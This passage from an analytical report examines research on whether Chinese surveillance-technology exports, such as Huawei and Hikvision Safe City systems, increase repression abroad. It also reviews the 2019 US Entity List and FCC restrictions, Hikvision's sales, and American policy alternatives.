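The timing of imports is also evidence about motive. Beraja and colleagues compared each autocracy or weak democracy with itself in different years. When political unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of importing surveillance AI from China in the same year was about 7 percentage points higher (0.073, standard error 0.041). This baseline result is weak and not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, though it is slightly stronger (0.094, standard error 0.047) when they allow each country its own time trend. They found no similar rise in mature democracies, in imports from the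 United States or in China's other frontier exports. Their measure of unrest, based on an automated reading of news reports, is also very broad and includes demands, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

Beraja and colleagues trace the industry's strength to demand inside China. Local police departments bought face recognition, partly to suppress unrest. The contracts gave companies access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which they used to train their software. Companies that won these contracts developed more products and became more likely to export. The Chinese state therefore did a great deal to create the supply, but for its own policing. Foreign governments that also worried about unrest would then find a product that already suited them, even if no one in Beijing promoted it.

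Beijing may also subsidise these exports. Beraja and colleagues could not test this directly, but they found no sign that countries receiving more Chinese aid import more Chinese surveillance AI. In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, however, the political scientists Carter and Carter (2025) found that Huawei projects were more likely in countries already receiving Chinese aid. But they took their list of projects from AidData's record of Chinese development finance, which makes a link with aid much less surprising.

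The two studies disagree less about regime type than they seem to, as do Beraja and Greitens, because each team measured something different.

| Study | What it measures | Result for regime type |
|---|---|---|
| Greitens | Whether a country has a Chinese policing platform | Little correlation with level of democracy |
| Beraja and colleagues | Whether China sells surveillance AI to a country, adjusted for GDP and distance and compared with other frontier technologies | 22 points more likely for autocracies and weak democracies |
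| Carter and Carter | Value of Huawei projects in Chinese development finance | No effect after controls |

China's surveillance AI deals in Beraja's data are split almost evenly between mature democracies and the group of autocracies and weak democracies, which fits Greitens's finding that democracy hardly predicts adoption. But autocracies and weak democracies have smaller economies on average, so they would be expected to buy less, and a bias toward them appears when economies of similar size are compared. The two datasets also differ in what they count, since a country can count once in Greitens's for a single police platform and appear in Beraja's for a sale to a private company.

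Income may account for part of the bias that remains. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for total GDP but not for GDP per person, and weak democracies tend to be poorer than mature ones. When Carter and Carter controlled for GDP per person, population and other factors, they found that poorer countries received more from Huawei and that regime type no longer mattered. CSIS likewise judged income to be about as good a predictor as freedom. Some of autocracies' apparent preference for Chinese surveillance systems could therefore reflect poorer countries' need for low prices. Income less easily explains why imports rise in years of unrest, because a country's income changes little from one year to the next. However, that rise is the less certain of Beraja and colleagues' results.

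### What happened after the sale

In 2020 Greitens described rigorous evidence on the effects of these platforms outside China as "thin to nonexistent". Carter and Carter have since produced the most careful estimate of whether Chinese technology increases repression. They studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. They looked at four kinds of digital repression: blocking websites, shutting down the internet, monitoring social media and arresting people for what they post. For each, they used scores from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate political conditions in each country.

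Carter and Carter built a synthetic counterfactual for each recipient, an estimate of how much repression it would have had without Huawei. They did this because recipients were poorer and more populous than other countries to begin with, so a simple comparison would mislead. They used autocracies that received no Huawei projects to model how repression changes over time. They then fitted the model to each recipient's own record over at least five years before its first large transfer, and projected it forward. The effect is the average difference between the recipients' actual scores and these projections. They repeated this separately for democracies.

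In autocracies, transfers of at least $1 million raised the score for website filtering by 0.399 points. The average autocracy scores 0.94, about the level of Uganda in 2021, and the average democracy scores −1.28, about the level of Canada or France. For an average autocracy, such a transfer therefore widened the 2.22-point gap with the average democracy by 18 percent.

The increases for internet shutdowns (0.433) and social media monitoring (0.395) were similar, and the increase for arrests was about half as large (0.207). The effects took a year or two to appear, as one would expect if the equipment took time to install. Larger transfers generally had larger effects, except on arrests.

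Carter and Carter found that Huawei transfers had no consistent effect in democracies. Filtering and monitoring rose slightly, while shutdowns and arrests fell slightly, and few of these changes were statistically significant. But in democracies with weak courts, media or civil society, transfers were associated with more shutdowns and social media monitoring. Their main example of an elected government misusing the technology is Zambia, where security forces under President Edward Lungu used it to intercept journalists' encrypted messages and track them down.

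Carter and Carter tested whether V-Dem's experts simply assume the worst about countries where China is active. Chinese aid and weapons should have produced the same prejudice, but they found no similar effect from either. They also obtained similar results with Freedom House's separate ratings of internet freedom. It is harder to rule out that a ruler decided to crack down and ordered the equipment as part of the same plan. The synthetic counterfactual accounts for a country's past, but not for a decision that its past gave no sign of. In that case the equipment may still have helped the ruler carry out the plan, but the estimate would include some repression that would have happened without Huawei.

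The study is only indirect evidence about Safe City platforms. Communications made up 90 percent of the projects' value, and most of the rest was energy. A typical project was more like a phone network than a command centre, although some included cameras, such as Kampala's first 20. All four outcomes concern the internet, so they do not include arrests of protesters with the help of cameras, as in Uganda. An effect on filtering is easy to understand because Huawei's networks often contain devices that inspect traffic and can block websites, which street cameras cannot do. The data also end in 2017, two years before Uganda's full system became public. Carter and Carter think Safe City contracts are more likely to assist repression than, say, training for university students, but they could not test this because Huawei is secretive about its contracts.

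Beraja and colleagues study surveillance imports more directly, but cannot show that they made elections worse. They measured the quality of elections, including whether the opposition could run and whether the media were biased, and compared the years around 2006 with those around 2020. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, quality declined more where governments had imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. One of 21 countries with above-median imports of this kind became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of 23 others. With so few countries, chance could easily produce that difference. Imports of Chinese arms also rose in years of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore interpret both the surveillance imports and the worsening elections as results of a government's move towards tighter control.

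They found a similar decline where autocracies and weak democracies had imported surveillance AI from the United States during unrest. The estimated decline is slightly larger for American imports than for Chinese ones (−0.671 against −0.556), but so is the standard error (0.360 against 0.209). The similarity suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality, though the American estimate is too imprecise to establish this. But Carter and Carter argue that Huawei is distinctive, because growth in internet, broadband and telephone subscriptions had no comparable effect on repression. A sharper test would compare autocracies that bought their networks from Huawei with those that bought from Ericsson or Nokia.

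## The 2019 US Entity List designations and the restrictions that followed

In May and October 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and several other Chinese companies on its Entity List. Exporters need a licence, which officials can refuse, to send a listed company any goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules. A listing restricts the company's purchases from the United States but not its sales to other countries, so a mayor in Kenya or Serbia could order Hikvision cameras as freely after October 2019 as before.

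Officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide who goes on the Entity List. They can add a company by majority vote but can remove it only unanimously. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted or may act against US national security or foreign policy interests, but they don't need a conviction. The licence requirement covers any transaction in which the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. It applies wherever the sale takes place, according to an alert on the legal site JD Supra, so a distributor in Singapore needs a licence to sell Hikvision an American chip.

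### The reasons Washington gave

Huawei's listing took effect on 16 May 2019, the day of Adam Schiff's warning in Congress, but the legal grounds given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) concern Iran. Federal prosecutors in New York had charged Huawei on 13 counts. They alleged, among other things, that it had supplied American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence and had conspired to obstruct the Treasury office that enforces the sanctions. Huawei pleaded not guilty.

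The Bureau of Industry and Security also listed 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 countries and territories, because it believed that Huawei would otherwise use them to get around the restrictions. They included HiSilicon, which makes Huawei's chips. None of the 68 was in Ecuador, Kenya, Uganda or Serbia. Officials were to deny licence applications by default, but within a week the bureau issued a temporary general licence that allowed limited categories of trade, JD Supra reported. The bureau later added 46 more affiliates.

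The October listing was about Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims on a mass scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names 28 entities. Twenty were Xinjiang police bodies, including a police college. The other eight were companies that the bureau accused of enabling repression and high-technology surveillance there: Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu, Xiamen Meiya Pico and Yixin. Officials would again deny license applications by default, with exceptions for a few kinds of goods, such as protection against chemical agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the bureau had listed companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve US-controlled goods. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations and told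 the United States to stop interfering in China's internal affairs.

Neither rule mentions Safe City platforms or the sale of surveillance equipment to foreign police, and neither names ZTE or CEIEC, although both companies sell complete systems abroad. The continued exports are therefore not a fair reason to call the listings a failure. Using the listings against those exports would require evidence that they also work for a purpose the bureau did not state.

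### Closing the American market

Other measures limit what Americans can buy from these companies. In a defence act of August 2018, Congress barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications and video equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and the radio maker Hytera. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later relied on the same act to put their equipment on its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk. Almost any product that emits radio waves needs FCC approval before it can be sold in the United States.

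In November 2022 the FCC stopped approving new equipment on the list, but shops could still sell models it had already approved. In October 2025 it created a procedure for restricting those older models too (FCC, 2025). It used the procedure on 26 June 2026 in the notice *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), which prohibits the import and marketing of older models. The prohibition took effect on 16 July, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

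The June ban covers some video and radio equipment only for certain uses, namely public safety, government buildings, critical infrastructure and other national security purposes. Importers may still bring in the older models for other uses, as Hikvision had asked. A shopkeeper can therefore buy a newly imported older Hikvision camera, but a police department can't buy one for its work. The ban on using them to guard critical infrastructure is on hold because a federal appeals court threw out the FCC's definition of that term in 2024. Americans may also keep using whatever they have already bought. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that had urged the FCC to act, overstated the ban's scope in *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), describing it as covering all equipment from companies on the list.

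Small American dealers objected to the cost. One electrical firm said all of its revenue came from Hikvision products, and another dealer had $500,000 worth of them in stock. The FCC replied that lost sales did not outweigh the security risk, which it said no commenter had disputed.

Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has also refused to approve devices from any manufacturer, in any country, if they contain certain processing components from companies on the list. The law firm Wiley explains in *Covered List Roundup* that the refusal depends on whether the component's maker could itself have won approval for the finished product. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the FCC blocked the first two devices on 22 October, a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with HiSilicon chips. This rule could affect trade outside the United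 States more than the earlier ones did, since a Korean or Taiwanese camera maker that wants American customers now has a reason to avoid HiSilicon chips.

Hikvision sued the FCC in December 2025, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority and had no sound basis for restricting approved products. The appeal judges did not seem persuaded at a hearing in October 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. When the FCC announced the June ban, neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters, according to its report *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (AsiaOne, 2026).

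Some American allies have taken similar steps. In November 2022 Britain told government departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the manufacturer is subject to China's intelligence law. Australia began removing Hikvision and Dahua cameras from government buildings in 2023, and in June 2025 Canada ordered Hikvision's Canadian subsidiary to close. These measures protect the countries that adopt them from possible spying, but they do little for people under police surveillance in places such as Kampala.

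### Hikvision's sales and chips since 2019

Hikvision's overseas sales grew after the listing, rising 55 percent from 7.54 billion yuan in the first half of 2020, according to EqualOcean, to 11.71 billion in the first half of 2022, according to the security trade site asmag. For all of 2025, Hikvision (2026) reported overseas sales of 27.22 billion yuan ($3.81 billion), or 29 percent of its revenue, and sustained growth in emerging markets.

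Hikvision's sales growth appears to have slowed after 2022. The 2025 figure averages 13.6 billion yuan per half-year, only 16 percent more than in the first half of 2022. The comparison is rough, because sales can vary with the season and the 2025 figure covers only what Hikvision calls its main business. The slowdown followed the FCC's 2022 rules and the first allied bans, which may have reduced its sales, but weaker demand or competition may also have done so. The pandemic disrupted trade in the first half of 2020, which made later growth look stronger.

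Hikvision's *2025 Half Year Report* warns investors that protectionist policies in some countries make exporting harder, and Hikvision's *2026 Half Year Report* (2026) adds that barriers to doing business across borders have risen significantly. The company has responded by selling more abroad. In Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the board promised to keep increasing both its spending on overseas marketing and the overseas share of revenue. Total revenue grew only 0.01 percent in 2025, which gives the company good reason to look for customers outside China.

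The Entity List should hurt Chinese camera makers most directly by limiting their access to chips. Hikvision's accounts show no obvious damage. In the first quarter of 2026 its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose by more than four percentage points to 49 percent. A company struggling to find chips would probably pay more for its parts and lose margin, although a change in product mix could hide this. The FCC found that HiSilicon was still selling chips for surveillance cameras in October 2026, more than seven years after its own listing, and advertising built-in face detection. Chinese camera makers therefore have at least one domestic source, but the finding does not indicate how many chips HiSilicon can supply or how they compare with American ones.

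### Whether restrictions slow the spread

Restrictions could slow the spread of Safe City platforms in two main ways. Chinese systems might become worse or more expensive without American parts, and the companies would have less money to develop products and undercut competitors elsewhere if they lost American customers. Both effects are plausible, but there is little sign so far that either has changed what foreign police forces buy. Serbia's interior ministry, for example, bought its expanded Huawei network in March 2024, almost five years after Huawei's listing.

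A single purchase can't show whether the restrictions reduced sales to police. Neither can Hikvision's revenue, which includes cameras for homes and shops and might have grown faster without the restrictions. A proper test would compare the police contracts of the listed companies with those of unlisted competitors, before and after 2019. The trade data of Beraja and colleagues end in 2021, only two years after the listings, and no one appears to have published such a comparison for later years.

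The restrictions may also push the companies towards the buyers that worry their critics most. If Hikvision loses customers in the United States, Britain and Canada, it has more reason to sell in countries with weaker courts. Its growth in emerging markets fits this account, but cities are also growing fastest in poorer countries, so those countries might have bought more cameras anyway.

### Financed alternatives and American warnings

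*Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the case for competing with China rather than only restricting it. Chilukuri and Scanlon share the usual concerns about espionage, dependence and authoritarian technology, but they call any attempt to stop Chinese technology everywhere "doomed to fail" because China is the largest trading partner of most of the world and much of what it sells is harmless. They want the United States to concentrate on six fields, including smart cities, and on important partners such as the Philippines, Indonesia, Kenya and Egypt.

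Most of their proposals involve money. They would quadruple the lending authority of the US development finance agency to $240 billion and require the US export bank to put at least half of its lending into advanced technology and projects that counter China. American embassies would also find out when a country's existing systems are due for replacement and prepare an alternative in time. This would cost little and address the fear that buyers of Chinese systems become locked in. The larger sums are less certain. The G7 countries promised $600 billion for infrastructure abroad, and Chilukuri and Scanlon calculate that the United States has mobilised only a tenth of that. An American lender would also have to compete with loans as cheap as the one China Eximbank gave the Philippines.

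A cheaper American platform would reduce China's influence but not necessarily repression, given Beraja and colleagues' tentative findings on American exports. Chilukuri and Scanlon want American smart city systems to respect democratic values. For a police buyer, that would require enforceable conditions, such as limits on which databases the cameras can search. A government that wants to watch its opponents could avoid them by turning back to Huawei.

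Greitens argued in her 2020 paper that the local officials who choose these systems often have to show results before the next election. China's closed, ready-made systems suit these officials because such systems start working sooner than the open ones Washington prefers, even if they are harder to adapt later. She therefore advised American officials to speak to local leaders about local problems, and to "talk less about China itself". General warnings about China can also conflict with other American aims. In Latin America, for example, Washington wanted less crime so that fewer people would migrate north.

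She called export controls, sanctions and investment restrictions valuable, preferably in coordination with other democracies, but she also wanted work on rules that these measures don't affect. As of late 2019, Chinese companies had submitted all the proposals for surveillance technology standards made to the UN's telecommunications agency since 2016, and the agency had adopted half of them. She also suggested using foreign aid to help weak democracies write legal safeguards. Carter and Carter's later results for democracies with weak institutions support this suggestion.

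Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, accepts that Chinese systems can create security risks and make intrusive monitoring seem normal. But he argues that many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America hear American warnings as geopolitics, because Western companies and security agencies have long taken part in the trade in spyware and surveillance tools. His example is Pegasus, phone spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group. He also argues that the US misunderstands why governments buy Chinese systems. After gunmen from the Islamist group Al-Shabaab killed dozens of people at Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall in 2013, Huawei's cameras let the Kenyan government show the public that it was acting. Chinese suppliers offered the loan, equipment, training and maintenance together, though Jili argues that the hurried loan weakened competition and public scrutiny.

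His point about hypocrisy explains why a warning may fail to persuade, but it does not make the warning wrong. The United States has also been less selective than he suggests, since the Commerce Department put NSO Group on the Entity List in November 2021. His point about the wider market is stronger. Controls on Chinese companies would not have stopped the Serbian security agency from spying on activists' phones, because the agency used Israeli and Serbian tools.

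American warnings may have more influence where people in the buying country already share the concern, as in Malta and the Philippines. Both countries had critics who could publicly press the government, which supports Greitens's advice to start from local concerns. Neither case shows how much influence Washington had apart from the domestic opposition.
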